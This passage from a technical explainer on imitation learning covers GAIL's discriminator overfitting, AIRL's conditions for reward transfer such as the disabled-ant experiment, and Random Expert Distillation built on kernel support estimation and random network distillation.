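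Two further tests support this explanation. GAIL did much better when training runs started from the block positions in the demonstrations, so that the discriminator could no longer use those positions to identify the expert. The researchers also recorded 25 more demonstrations that they did not use in training. The discriminator gave values near 1 to the demonstrations it had trained on but below 0.5 to the new ones, so it wrongly classified real expert behaviour as the learner's.

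Their fix, TRAIL, uses the first 10 frames of each run, when neither the expert nor the learner has done much yet. Any difference between them at that point is probably irrelevant. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, training reverses its objective on them, so the discriminator unlearns whatever it was using to tell them apart. With the extra blocks, TRAIL scored about 180, better than the human demonstrators.

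An ordinary penalty for overfitting can't make the discriminator ignore only the irrelevant blocks, because it contains no information about which block matters. The discriminator still needs the blocks' positions to reward lifting the red one. TRAIL relies on a person's judgement that the early frames are irrelevant, so it could miss a misleading difference that appears only later in a run. It also relied on random changes to the images, such as cropping and adjusting brightness. Without them, its score with the extra blocks fell to about 10.

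The block positions are a problem only when demonstrations are limited, since with enough of them the expert's starting positions would look like the learner's. More data would not help in another of the researchers' tests, where the expert's gripper was a different colour from the learner's. GAIL's performance dropped in that test, while TRAIL still solved the task. The different colours violate the theory's assumption that the expert and the learner can produce the same states.

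### Traffic and table games

With several learners, one learner's reward can depend on another's mistakes. *DecompGAIL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in simulated traffic, where a single policy drives all the cars and a discriminator scores each car together with its surroundings. If two cars collide, a nearby car driving well gets a low reward, because collisions are rare in recordings of real traffic. The problem gets worse as the discriminator is given more neighbours. It stems from the theory, which covers one learner in an unchanging environment.

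Guo and colleagues split the discriminator into two parts. One scores how a car moves relative to the road, and the other scores the car together with one neighbour at a time, giving closer neighbours more weight. Neither part takes interactions between two neighbours as input. Training was more stable than with a shared, undivided discriminator, and the method achieved the best realism to date on a 2025 benchmark of simulated traffic.

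Irrelevant details can be hard to notice because training may look successful. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) is a benchmark based on a table game in which players hit a ball with a peg. The GAIL learner played badly, even though its discriminator's loss of about 0.68 and accuracy of 55–60% were close to the 0.69 and 50% that perfect imitation would give. The researchers froze the discriminator at times to stabilise training, which may partly explain its modest accuracy.

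When the researchers examined the discriminator's output, they found that it fell steadily as the peg moved away from the ball. Staying near the ball is typical of a good player, but it isn't enough to win. They also suspect that the discriminator could distinguish the expert from the learner by the size of their movements alone. Their implementation gave it only one moment at a time, and they suggest adding a history of recent observations. The output did confirm the distance-to-ball term in the expert's hand-written reward, so the researchers think such a discriminator could help in designing rewards by hand, even when its own reward doesn't work.

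## AIRL and the ant with disabled legs: does a learned reward transfer?

When GAIL succeeds, its discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything, so its final reward carries no information about what the expert wanted. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) also trains a policy against a discriminator, but structures the discriminator so that training produces a usable reward. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) tested whether such a reward could be used to train a four-legged robot to move forward after they disabled two of its legs.

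### A discriminator that contains a reward

To tell expert from learner, an ordinary discriminator has to work out how likely each of them is to produce a given behaviour. It doesn't need to estimate the learner's half of this, because the learner's policy gives the probability of every action. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, therefore wrote the known probability into the formula:

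D(τ) = exp(f(τ)) / (exp(f(τ)) + π(τ))

Here π(τ) is the probability that the learner produces trajectory τ, and the discriminator only has to learn f. They proved that training a policy against this discriminator is equivalent to guided cost learning, the sampling-based form of maximum entropy IRL.

Their paper was purely theoretical. When Fu and colleagues tried the method, judging whole trajectories gave such noisy estimates that it worked only on the simplest of four benchmark tasks. They applied the same formula to single state-action pairs instead:

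D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a | s). The second term is a bonus for randomness, so the learner is doing maximum entropy reinforcement learning with f as its reward.

If the learner matches the expert's policy, the best discriminator outputs 0.5, which requires exp(f) = π_E, or f = log π_E. Taking the logarithm of a cloned policy gives the same reward. Unlike GAIL's final reward, this one still ranks actions by how likely the expert is to choose them.

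### Why f is the wrong thing to transfer

For a maximum entropy expert, log π_E(a | s) equals the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). The advantage measures how good an action is compared with the value of the state, counting everything that happens afterwards, so it depends on the dynamics as well as the reward.

The earlier environment with states A and B shows the problem. The true reward is 1 for each step in B and 0 in A, and γ is 0.9. An expert who gives randomness a weight of 1 picks the better action ("move" in A and "stay" in B) 71% of the time. So f is −0.34 for those two actions and −1.24 for the others.

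If an engineer swaps the buttons, f fails as the shaped reward did earlier. The advantage rewards pressing the button the expert pressed rather than reaching the state the expert wanted, so an agent in A keeps pressing "move" and never leaves.

### Separating reward from value

Fu and colleagues' solution was to split f into two learned functions:

f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

The function g is meant to be the reward. The other two terms have the form of reward shaping, with h as the potential, and are meant to account for the part of the advantage that comes from the dynamics. In the example, this gives four equations.

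| State and action | Value of f | Split |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | −1.24 | g(A) + 0.9h(A) − h(A) |
| A, move | −0.34 | g(A) + 0.9h(B) − h(A) |
| B, stay | −0.34 | g(B) + 0.9h(B) − h(B) |
| B, move | −1.24 | g(B) + 0.9h(A) − h(B) |

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.9(h(B) − h(A)) = 0.9, so h(B) is 1 higher than h(A). Putting this into the equations for "stay" shows that g(B) is also 1 higher than g(A), which is the true difference in reward. Only a constant remains unknown, and it doesn't affect which actions are best here. When the buttons are swapped, an agent trained on g learns to press "stay" in A and reaches B.

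### What the theorem requires

Fu and colleagues proved that, under several conditions, g equals the true reward plus a constant and h equals the expert's value function plus a constant. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* shows that the result can fail if any one of these conditions is not met.

First, both the true reward and g must depend only on the state. If g could also depend on the action, it could equal f, with h at zero, and the discriminator would work just as well. Fu and colleagues also proved a converse, that when the true reward depends only on the state, a learned reward that gives the right policy under all dynamics can't depend on the action. RED's reward depends on the action, so it has this problem. A state-only version would avoid it, but would still reward the corridor robot as much for being in cell 2 as for being at the dock.

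A state-only reward can't account for costs that depend on the action, such as energy use in some tasks. It can also make plain imitation harder. On HalfCheetah, with unchanged dynamics, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with a state-action reward.

The dynamics must also be deterministic. The split uses h(s'), the potential of the state that actually followed, while the advantage averages over all the states that could have followed. If an action leads at random to one of two states, the split generally gives that action a different value for each state, while its advantage is a single value.

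The third condition, decomposability, requires every state to be linked to every other, either directly or through a chain of links. Two states are directly linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. Suppose the corridor is a ring of six cells and the robot has to move one cell at every step. It then alternates between odd and even cells, so no odd cell is linked to an even one. A learned reward could include a large bonus for odd cells without affecting the robot's behaviour, because the robot spends every second step in an odd cell whatever it does. If new dynamics let the robot stand still, it might stop in the wrong cell to collect the bonus. The original corridor meets the condition because the end walls let the robot stay in cells 1 and 5.

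Finally, training has to reach its exact optimum, and the data has to cover every relevant state. If the learner still differs from the expert, f partly reflects that difference. Fu and colleagues noticed that a reward taken from the end of training often suits only the latest policy and is hard to use for training a new one. To reduce this, they also trained the discriminator on the learner's behaviour from the previous 20 rounds.

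### When outcomes are random

When the dynamics are random, a natural fix is to replace h(s') with its predicted average over possible next states. According to the lecture note, this idea comes from Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2024) and makes the formula fit the advantage, but it doesn't guarantee that the learned reward is correct.

Suppose there are three states in a row and two buttons that work the same way in every state. One button always leads to the middle state. The other leads to the left or right state with equal probability. A learned reward could add 1 in the left state and subtract 1 in the right one. The average effect of this change is zero for both buttons, so the expert would behave the same way with or without it. But if a new environment had a button that led straight to the left state, an agent might press it only because of the added 1.

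All three states in this example are linked, so decomposability is not enough when outcomes are random. This contradicts a broader theorem in Fu and colleagues' paper, which does not require deterministic dynamics. Their proof assumes that all possible next states must have the same potential, but only the average potential of the next state has to be the same for each action. The dynamics must be varied enough to rule out every hidden change of this kind.

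Economists usually rely on outside knowledge of the reward for one action in each state. In a classic study of bus maintenance, that action was replacing the engine, and the model included the replacement cost. If economists also know the dynamics, they can recover the reward even when it depends on actions and the outcomes are random.

### The maze and the ant

Fu and colleagues started with small, randomly generated environments of 16 states and 4 actions, in which one state had a reward of 1. When the learned reward depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on it was optimal under new dynamics. When the learned reward also depended on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped version of the advantage, and the new policy did only slightly better than random actions.

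The two main tests used continuous states and actions. In each, the researchers learned a reward in one environment and used it to train a new policy in a changed one. They also trained a policy on the true reward in the changed environment, and tested GAIL's original policy there without retraining it.

In the first test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. During training, it had to go left around a wall. The researchers then moved the wall so that the point had to go right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently led to the goal. The state-action rewards encouraged the point to take the old path, which the wall now blocked. The policy GAIL had learned during training scored −29.9, and the method that judges whole trajectories scored about −40 with a state-action reward and −42 with a state-only one.

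In the second test, the researchers trained on a healthy four-legged "ant" and then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The healthy ant ran sideways, but the disabled one had to turn to face forward and crawl with its hind legs, a gait that appeared in none of the demonstrations.

| Source of the disabled ant's policy | Average score over 5 runs |
|---|---|
| Trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
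| Trained on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Trained on the whole-trajectory method's state-only reward | −43.4 |
| Trained on the whole-trajectory method's state-action reward | −44.8 |
| GAIL's old policy, not retrained | −58.8 |

AIRL's state-action reward did not get the ant moving forward either. The comparison between AIRL's two rewards is the most informative, because only the form of the reward differs. The whole-trajectory method had already done badly in the original environments, so its failure here is weak evidence about transfer. GAIL's policy was not retrained on the new body, so its score doesn't show how a policy trained there on GAIL's reward would have done.

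The state-only reward produced the right kind of movement, but the ant scored only 41% of what it did when trained on the true reward. We can't use the theorem to determine how much of that gap comes from the reward, because nobody can check that training on a simulated robot reached its exact optimum.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers have had mixed results with these tests. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a variant of AIRL that adds a measure of how much influence the agent has over its future states. With this variant, policies came close to the expert's score on both tests in all five trials.

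*Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a version of AIRL that reuses experience from earlier in training. It solved the shifted maze, though with widely varying scores, but failed on the disabled ant. The paper suggests that the original experiment may have been helped by the ant's design, because Fu and colleagues had enlarged the other two legs. *f-IRL* (2020) also tested AIRL on the ant, using the original study's environment code, and could not match the published score. Its own method, which learns a reward by matching how often the expert visits each state, did get the disabled ant to crawl forward. A learned reward can therefore transfer to this robot, but AIRL doesn't reliably learn one that does.

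In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) argue that using an off-policy reinforcement learning algorithm inside AIRL makes the updates too erratic to recover the reward. They propose learning the reward with an on-policy algorithm, PPO, and then training the new policy with an off-policy one, SAC, which needs fewer interactions with the environment.

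They tested this on three maze transfers, the disabled ant, and an ant with legs twice as long. Their combination scored close to SAC trained on the true reward. When they also used SAC to learn the reward, it transferred poorly. This fits the failure of the 2020 off-policy version and is good evidence that the choice of algorithm matters.

Their theoretical defence of AIRL is weaker. They replace decomposability with a condition on P, the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another under the expert's policy. P − I must have rank n − 1, where I is the identity matrix and n is the number of states. This means that an agent following the expert's policy must always end up in the same part of the environment, wherever it starts. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same condition and argues that AIRL can fail in decomposable environments that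 don't meet it.

But the ring of six cells meets the rank condition, and a bonus for odd cells still goes undetected there. The condition depends only on the average movement under one policy, whereas a change to the reward stays hidden only if it leaves the comparison between actions intact. Zhang and colleagues also proved that large random tables almost always meet their condition. In those tables, nearly every state can lead directly to nearly every other, while a robot can only move to nearby states.

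### Using demonstrations from several environments

Instead of restricting the reward, a learner can observe experts who share the same reward but act under different dynamics. The rank test of Rolland and colleagues shows when two such experts are enough to guarantee transfer, but it assumes that the learner knows their policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) showed in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that passing the test does not guarantee transfer when the learner has only a finite number of demonstrations.

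In their example, an agent gets a reward of 1 in one of two states. In both training environments, its actions have almost no effect on where it goes next, so the experts choose almost at random. The environments differ just enough to pass the rank test, but the opposite of the true reward explains the experts' choices nearly as well as the true one. If the agent then moves to an environment where it can choose to stay in the rewarded state, training on the reversed reward teaches it to leave.

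Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how much two environments differ. Each environment has its own set of shaping terms that leave behaviour unchanged. These sets are flat spaces, like planes, and the angles between them measure how close a shaping term from one set comes to leaving behaviour unchanged in the other environment. If the angles are large enough and the learned reward explains both experts well enough, the reward transfers to any dynamics with limited loss.

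Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also proved that a reward learned from a single expert can transfer to small changes in the dynamics. Their result is consistent with Skalse and Abate's proof that any change removes the guarantee, because they consider only rewards within fixed bounds and accept a small loss, unlike Skalse and Abate, whose worst cases can use shaping terms of any size.

Villin and colleagues used these ideas to develop a method for choosing the dynamics under which to collect demonstrations. It suits a laboratory that can easily change the friction or weight of an object but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. The method first collects demonstrations under each available set of dynamics in turn. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it selects the dynamics under which further demonstrations would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

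After this initial phase, the worst loss across the available dynamics shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds of demonstrations. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward. The theory assumes finitely many states and actions, a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and an expert whose choices have a known degree of randomness. Unlike AIRL's theorem, it allows the reward to depend on actions.

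Deliberately changing the environment may not be necessary. Rolland and colleagues point out that one expert in one environment could provide the same information if the dynamics change over time, for instance because friction varies, and the expert adapts.

Someone who can't get more demonstrations could use Lazzati and Metelli's worst-case approach to choose a policy for the new environment. But their algorithm, Rob-ReL, can't make that choice because it only compares two given policies.

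## Random Expert Distillation: a fixed reward from the expert's support

Random Expert Distillation (RED) learns its reward from the expert demonstrations alone and fixes it before policy training begins. By contrast, the reward AIRL has at the end of training often suits only the latest policy.

### The ideal reward

Wang and colleagues start from the support reward of the corridor example, which nobody can compute in practice:

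r(s, a) = 1 if (s, a) is in the expert's support, and 0 otherwise

Suppose there are only a few actions, and the expert always takes the same one in a given state. A learner that tries actions at random will soon find the one that earns a reward of 1, and will copy the expert exactly if it keeps taking that action. A later theorem confirms this for deterministic experts.

The learner has only a finite set of recordings, so it doesn't know the support. If actions are continuous, a random motor command almost never equals the expert's, so the learner would get a reward of 0 for nearly everything it tried. Wang and colleagues therefore wanted an estimate of the support that also gives partial reward to actions close to the expert's.

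### Testing membership with a kernel

Statisticians could already estimate a support from samples using a kernel, a function k(x, x') that measures how similar two points are. Here, a point is a state-action pair written as a list of numbers, and its similarity to itself is 1. Every kernel corresponds to a map φ from points to feature vectors, often with infinitely many entries, such that k(x, x') is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x').

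A point belongs to the estimated support if its feature vector lies in the span of the data's feature vectors, meaning it is a weighted sum of them. De Vito, Rosasco and Toigo (2012), in *Learning Sets with Separating Kernels*, show that this test works only if the kernel is rich enough. In their example, the data lie on a short segment through the origin of a plane. If the features are just the two coordinates, the span is the whole line containing the segment, so the test wrongly accepts points far beyond the segment's ends.

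A "separating" kernel avoids such mistakes. De Vito and colleagues proved that exp(−‖x − x'‖/σ) separates every closed set from the points outside it, while the more popular Gaussian kernel, which squares the distance, does not. Wang and colleagues mistakenly call the first kernel Gaussian, but they give its formula correctly and their argument still holds.

The squared distance from φ(x) to the span serves as a score:

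k(x, x) − K_xᵀ K⁻¹ K_x

K_x lists the similarity of x to each recorded pair, and K is the table of similarities between the recorded pairs. With a single recorded pair, the score is 1 − k², where k is the similarity between x and that pair. For σ = 1, the score is 0 at the recorded pair, 0.18 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.86 at a distance of 1. Because the score increases gradually with distance, it also provides the partial credit that continuous actions require.

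A finite sample determines some directions of the span poorly, so the method keeps only the strongest directions and accepts any point whose score is below a threshold. De Vito and colleagues proved that the estimated set converges to the true support as the sample grows, whatever the distribution of the data. Their theorem requires that the kernel separate the support, that the possible points fill a bounded region, and that the number of directions and the threshold change suitably with the sample size. It also assumes that samples are independent, but consecutive steps of a trajectory aren't.

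Under further conditions, De Vito and colleagues bound the error in the score, but the bound shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/3) for n samples, so halving it takes more than eight times the data. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up to RED, cites a faster rate of n^(−1/2) for the kernel method. At that rate, halving the bound takes four times the data.

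### From one projection to many regressions

Wang and colleagues wanted a version of this test that works with neural networks. They draw a random function f and fit a second function g to it, using only the expert's pairs as training examples. If both functions come from the kernel's function space, the smallest g that fits is the projection of f onto the span of the data. The error at any point x is then

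f(x) − g(x) = ⟨f, u(x)⟩

where u(x) is the part of φ(x) that lies outside the span. On the support, u(x) is zero, so the error is zero too.

Off the support, the error can still be zero by coincidence. Suppose u(x) = (0.3, 0.4), so the kernel score, its squared length, is 0.25. The random function f = (4, −3) gives an error of 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, and x wrongly passes the test. Another random function, f = (1, 1), gives an error of 0.7. Averaging the squared errors over many random functions solves this problem. If the entries of f are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average approaches 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25, the kernel score.

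This match requires random functions that vary equally in every direction. If the second entry of f had a variance of 0.01, the average would fall to about 0.09. If it never varied, a point that differed from the data only in that direction would always pass.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always clear how to draw random functions with this property, so RED lacks the kernel method's guarantee. No theorem ensures that the networks' error is zero only on the support, or that the estimated support converges to the true one as the data grow. Training a network by gradient descent also gives only an approximation of the projection.

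### Random network distillation

For the practical version, Wang and colleagues used a technique from *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018). That paper introduced it to help agents explore video games where points are rare, such as Montezuma's Revenge. A network with fixed random weights turns each screen image into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, learns to produce the same numbers for the images the agent has seen. The predictor's error is larger on unfamiliar images, and the agent receives this error as a bonus, so it looks for new places. With this bonus and no game score, agents consistently found more than half the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge.

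RED trains the predictor on the expert's state-action pairs and rewards small errors instead of large ones. Each number in the networks' output corresponds to one random regression, so one pair of networks replaces the whole collection.

When a predictor is trained to copy a fixed random network, its error has few causes other than unfamiliar inputs. The random network always gives the same output for the same input, and a predictor with the same architecture can represent it exactly. Any error therefore comes from a lack of similar training data, which is what RED needs to measure, or from imperfect training. If the predictor had to forecast the next state instead, its error would stay high wherever the dynamics are random, even in states the expert visited often.

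Burda and colleagues checked this on images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, then tested it on new images of that second digit. The error fell steadily as the number of training examples of the second digit rose.

The predictor might learn to copy the random network everywhere, and every state-action pair would then get the full reward. Neither Burda and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues saw this in their experiments. However, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found that a predictor larger than the random network sometimes became accurate on unfamiliar inputs when the inputs were robot states instead of images. They kept the two networks the same size.

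The scale of the inputs also matters because the random network can't adapt to its data. Badly scaled inputs may produce nearly constant outputs that carry little information. Burda and colleagues rescaled every input to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then clipped the results to between −5 and 5.

### Can the error detect an unfamiliar action?

RED needs to recognise unfamiliar actions as well as unfamiliar states, and researchers disagreed about whether random network distillation can do this. The evidence comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from recordings that include rewards and needs a penalty for actions the recordings don't cover. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (2021) reports that random network distillation failed to separate recorded state-action pairs from others when actions were continuous. An autoencoder, a network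 trained to reproduce its own input, worked better.

Nikulin and colleagues repeated the test on Walker2d and got the opposite result. The error was low for recorded actions and rose as they added more noise to them, much like the disagreement among 25 separately trained networks. The only difference they found in the earlier code was that its predictor had two fewer layers than the random network, so it may have been too small to fit even the recorded pairs. They could not confirm that the published experiments used this setting.

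They also found that the error can separate good actions from bad and still be hard to minimise, which a detection test can't reveal. When they trained a policy to minimise it, the policy often failed, and its actions sometimes moved further from the recorded ones. This happened because the random network used the usual design, which joins the state and action into one input list. The policy succeeded when the state was instead used to rescale and shift the features that the network computed from the action. Their policy followed the slope of the error directly. RED's robot experiments learn by trial and error instead, so they may not have the same difficulty.

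### What theory says about the error

The later paper *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* proves that uncertainty estimates obtained by fitting random networks never fall below those of an ideal Bayesian learner, and that they shrink to zero as data accumulate. For RED, this would mean that the reward for unfamiliar state-action pairs is no higher than such a learner's uncertainty would justify.

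Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, studied networks of infinite width. They proved that the average squared error then equals, apart from a constant factor, the variance of an ensemble, meaning the disagreement among many networks trained on the same data from different random starts. They also designed a modified random target for which the average squared error is

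Θ(x, x) − Θ_xᵀ Θ⁻¹ Θ_x

Here Θ is the neural tangent kernel, a similarity measure that depends on the network's architecture. The formula is the kernel score from above with Θ in place of k, so an infinitely wide network with the right target would compute the score that Wang and colleagues were trying to approximate. But RED uses the ordinary random target rather than this one, and the convergence theorem would still require Θ to be a separating kernel.

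Zanger and colleagues do not resolve the case of finite networks, which includes all real networks. In their simulation with 10 training points, widening the networks sharply reduced the gap between the network's error and the ensemble's variance.

### The reward and the algorithm

Wang and colleagues turn the error into a reward between 0 and 1:

r(s, a) = exp(−σ‖f_predictor(s, a) − f_random(s, a)‖²)

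This σ is separate from the kernel's and controls how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. Suppose each network outputs two numbers. For a recorded pair, the random network gives (0.30, −0.50) and the predictor gives (0.31, −0.52), so the squared error is 0.01² + 0.02² = 0.0005. For an unfamiliar pair, the outputs are (0.80, 0.10) and (0.40, −0.20), so the squared error is 0.25. A pair close to the expert's might have a squared error of 0.02.

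| Pair | Squared error | Reward, σ = 0.1 | Reward, σ = 10 | Reward, σ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.0005 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Close to the expert's | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Only the middle value of σ is useful. Wang and colleagues choose σ so that most of the expert's pairs get a reward close to 1. This criterion rules out 10,000 but allows 0.1, which would give almost every pair the same reward. A researcher therefore needs another way to check that σ is large enough.

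The full algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw the weights of the random network and fix them.
2. Train the predictor to match it on the expert's pairs.
3. Choose σ, which completes the reward.
4. Train a policy on this reward with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

The policy can start from random weights or from weights pretrained by behavioral cloning. Because the reward is fixed, an off-policy learner can reuse stored transitions without recalculating their rewards, whereas Discriminator-Actor-Critic must recalculate them.

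### A penalty for ending badly

Some tasks can end in disaster, such as a car crash. For these, Wang and colleagues add a reward at the last step T of a run:

r_term = −σ₂ · r̄ if σ₃ · r̄ > r(s_T, a_T), and 0 otherwise

Here r̄ is the average reward of the expert's recorded pairs, and σ₂ and σ₃ are positive numbers the researcher chooses. Suppose r̄ = 0.95, σ₂ = 10 and σ₃ = 0.5. A crash with a reward of 0.05 is below the limit of 0.475, so the learner gets −9.5. A run that ends in a familiar situation, with a reward of 0.9, gets no penalty.

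The paper's definition of r̄ includes a minus sign that must be a misprint. With a negative r̄, the left side of the condition would be negative and the right side positive, so the penalty would never apply.

The penalty relies on a person's judgement that ending a run in unfamiliar states is bad. Wang and colleagues used it only for a driving task.

### Two other rewards without a discriminator

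Wang and colleagues compared RED with GAIL and with two methods that, like RED, don't use a discriminator. Kim and Park's *Imitation Learning via Kernel Mean Embedding* introduced one of them, generative moment matching imitation learning (GMMIL). GMMIL extends Abbeel and Ng's feature matching by replacing the hand-picked features with a kernel's feature vectors. The learner tries to match its average feature vector to the expert's. With a Gaussian kernel, the two averages are equal only if the learner and the expert visit every state-action pair equally often.

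The best reward for this purpose has a formula, so nothing needs training. Apart from a scaling factor, it is

r(s, a) = average similarity to the expert's pairs − average similarity to the learner's pairs

If a pair has an average similarity of 0.6 to the expert's pairs and 0.2 to the learner's, its reward is 0.4. Once the learner behaves like the expert, both averages are 0.6 and the reward is 0. Like GAIL's reward, this one changes with the learner. Computing a pair's reward requires comparing it with all the expert's pairs and all the learner's latest ones, so the amount of computation grows with the data. But Kim and Park kept the total running time close to GAIL's by using a graphics processor.

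In the paper that introduced it, GMMIL matched or outperformed GAIL, by up to 41% when demonstrations were scarce. It also learned with five policy updates per batch of practice, a setting that stopped GAIL from learning on many of the robots.

The other alternative keeps RED's formula but uses an autoencoder's error, which is also lower for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones. This replaces the random functions in the regressions above with functions that each return one entry of the input. An autoencoder usually has a narrow middle layer so that it can't simply copy its input, but then it may reproduce even familiar inputs poorly. Wang and colleagues instead used a large autoencoder and penalised large weights, which also kept it from learning to copy every input.

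### A task with two actions

The first experiment is simple enough that the whole reward can be plotted. The state s is a random number between −1 and 1, the action a is either −1 or 1, and the true reward is a·s. The expert therefore picks the action with the same sign as the state, and its average reward is 0.5. The learner gets 5, 10, 50 or 100 of the expert's choices.

RED, the autoencoder and GAIL all learned the expert's policy, even from 5 examples. RED and the autoencoder learned it faster because their rewards favoured the right action in almost every state from the start. GAIL's discriminator at first classifies everything the learner does as non-expert, including correct actions. A discriminator with too many parameters also overfitted during training and gave arbitrary rewards for some states.

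GMMIL's reward was sometimes wrong, and its policy alternately improved and worsened without matching the expert. Wang and colleagues suspect that the averages were too noisy with so few samples.

In this task, the learner's actions don't affect which state comes next, so a mistake matters for only one step. The experiment therefore can't test whether RED helps a learner recover from mistakes, which is the main reason to learn a reward instead of cloning.

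### Five simulated robots

On the MuJoCo robots, each learner had four full expert trajectories. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the scores over 50 test runs.

| Robot | GAIL | GMMIL | Autoencoder | RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,614 ± 7 | 3,309 ± 26 | 3,478 ± 3 | 3,626 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,516 ± 549 | 3,464 ± 476 | 3,381 ± 102 | 3,072 ± 85 |
| Reacher | −32 ± 40 | −12 ± 5 | −11 ± 6 | −10 ± 5 |
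| Walker2d | 4,878 ± 2,848 | 2,967 ± 702 | 4,098 ± 118 | 4,481 ± 21 |
| Ant | 3,187 ± 904 | no result | 3,779 ± 423 | 3,553 ± 349 |

RED scored slightly higher than GAIL on Hopper and clearly higher on Reacher, where GAIL had done badly, but it came last on HalfCheetah. On Walker2d, GAIL had the higher average, but its scores varied greatly between test runs, while RED's were nearly identical. Wang and colleagues think the fixed reward probably explains this consistency. But the standard deviations come from test runs of finished policies, so they indicate that RED's Walker2d policy rarely falls but don't show that training with RED would produce an equally good policy every time.

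The GAIL scores in the table are the ones Ho and Ermon published in 2016, from tests under different conditions. Wang and colleagues used four full trajectories, which contain up to 4,000 state-action pairs, about 20 times as many as GAIL had on Hopper. But they limited practice to 5 million steps, a fifth of GAIL's. We therefore can't tell from the table which method is better.

The GMMIL column also needs some caution. Kim and Park had reported good results with GMMIL on Ant, but Wang and colleagues couldn't get it to work on that robot despite searching extensively for good settings.

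RED's reward is never negative, so it has the same survival bias as GAIL's −log(1 − D). This bias can explain only part of the result, because Kostrikov and colleagues' constant reward scored much lower on Hopper, and RED also did well on Reacher, where every run has the same length.

On Hopper, RED improved faster early in training than the other methods. The autoencoder could reach a similar score, but its results depended much more on the network's random starting weights.

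### One drive by a person

The last experiment used a single demonstration by a human driver in a simulator. The driver had to avoid obstacles placed at random in the lanes of a straight three-lane track while driving at about 100 km/h. The state consisted of 20 distance readings from a laser scanner, three numbers for the car's position and direction relative to the track, and the car's speed. The policy controlled the steering and the accelerator.

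Every method started from a cloned policy. The score is the distance driven before a collision, and a score of 7,485 means the car finished the track.

| Method | Average over 5 runs | Standard deviation | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 795 | 395 | 1,576 |
| BC | 1,033 | 474 | 1,956 |
| GMMIL | 2,024 | 981 | 3,624 |
| Autoencoder | 4,378 | 1,726 | 7,485 |
| RED | 4,825 | 1,552 | 7,485 |
| Human driver | 7,485 | 0 | 7,485 |

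RED got almost five times as far as BC on average, and finished the track at least once. With five runs and such large variation, its lead over the autoencoder could easily be luck, but its lead over GMMIL and GAIL is too large to be explained that way.

GAIL did no better than the cloned policy it started from. Wang and colleagues observed that it overfitted to the single demonstration, and that the car often lost the ability to avoid an obstacle after a discriminator update. GMMIL sometimes rewarded the moments just before a crash. The rewards of RED and the autoencoder were close to zero when the car hit or nearly hit something, or left the road.

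Neither reward contains any information about obstacles or road edges. The driver stayed away from both, so laser readings taken close to them look unlike anything in the recording and get a low reward. This works when unfamiliar situations are also dangerous, but an unusual but safe manoeuvre would get an equally low reward.

Only RED and the autoencoder used the penalty for ending badly, which matters in a task where every failure is a collision. Wang and colleagues did not test these two methods without the penalty or the other methods with it, so it is unclear how much of the lead comes from the fixed reward and how much from the penalty.

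### No push to explore

RED and the autoencoder did well on HalfCheetah and Ant only when the policy started as a clone of the expert, whereas GAIL and GMMIL could start from random weights. Some of RED's score on these two robots may therefore come from cloning, but Wang and colleagues do not report how the cloned policies performed before further training.

A changing reward may encourage exploration. GAIL's reward for a state-action pair falls as the learner visits it more often, which encourages the learner to try pairs it still visits too rarely. RED gives the same reward on every visit, so a learner that has found one kind of expert behaviour gains little by looking for the others.

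A random policy may also never come near the expert's data. Its rewards are then all close to zero and don't show it how to improve. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (Li, Huang and Su, 2025) addresses this with a second predictor, trained on the learner's own behaviour. The method slightly lowers the reward for pairs that are familiar from the learner's past, which pushes the learner towards new behaviour early in training. Later, the reward for resembling the expert dominates. In the paper's tests, learning was faster on simple tasks and reached better results on complex ones than with the expert's predictor alone. But the reward again depends on the learner, so it is no longer fixed.

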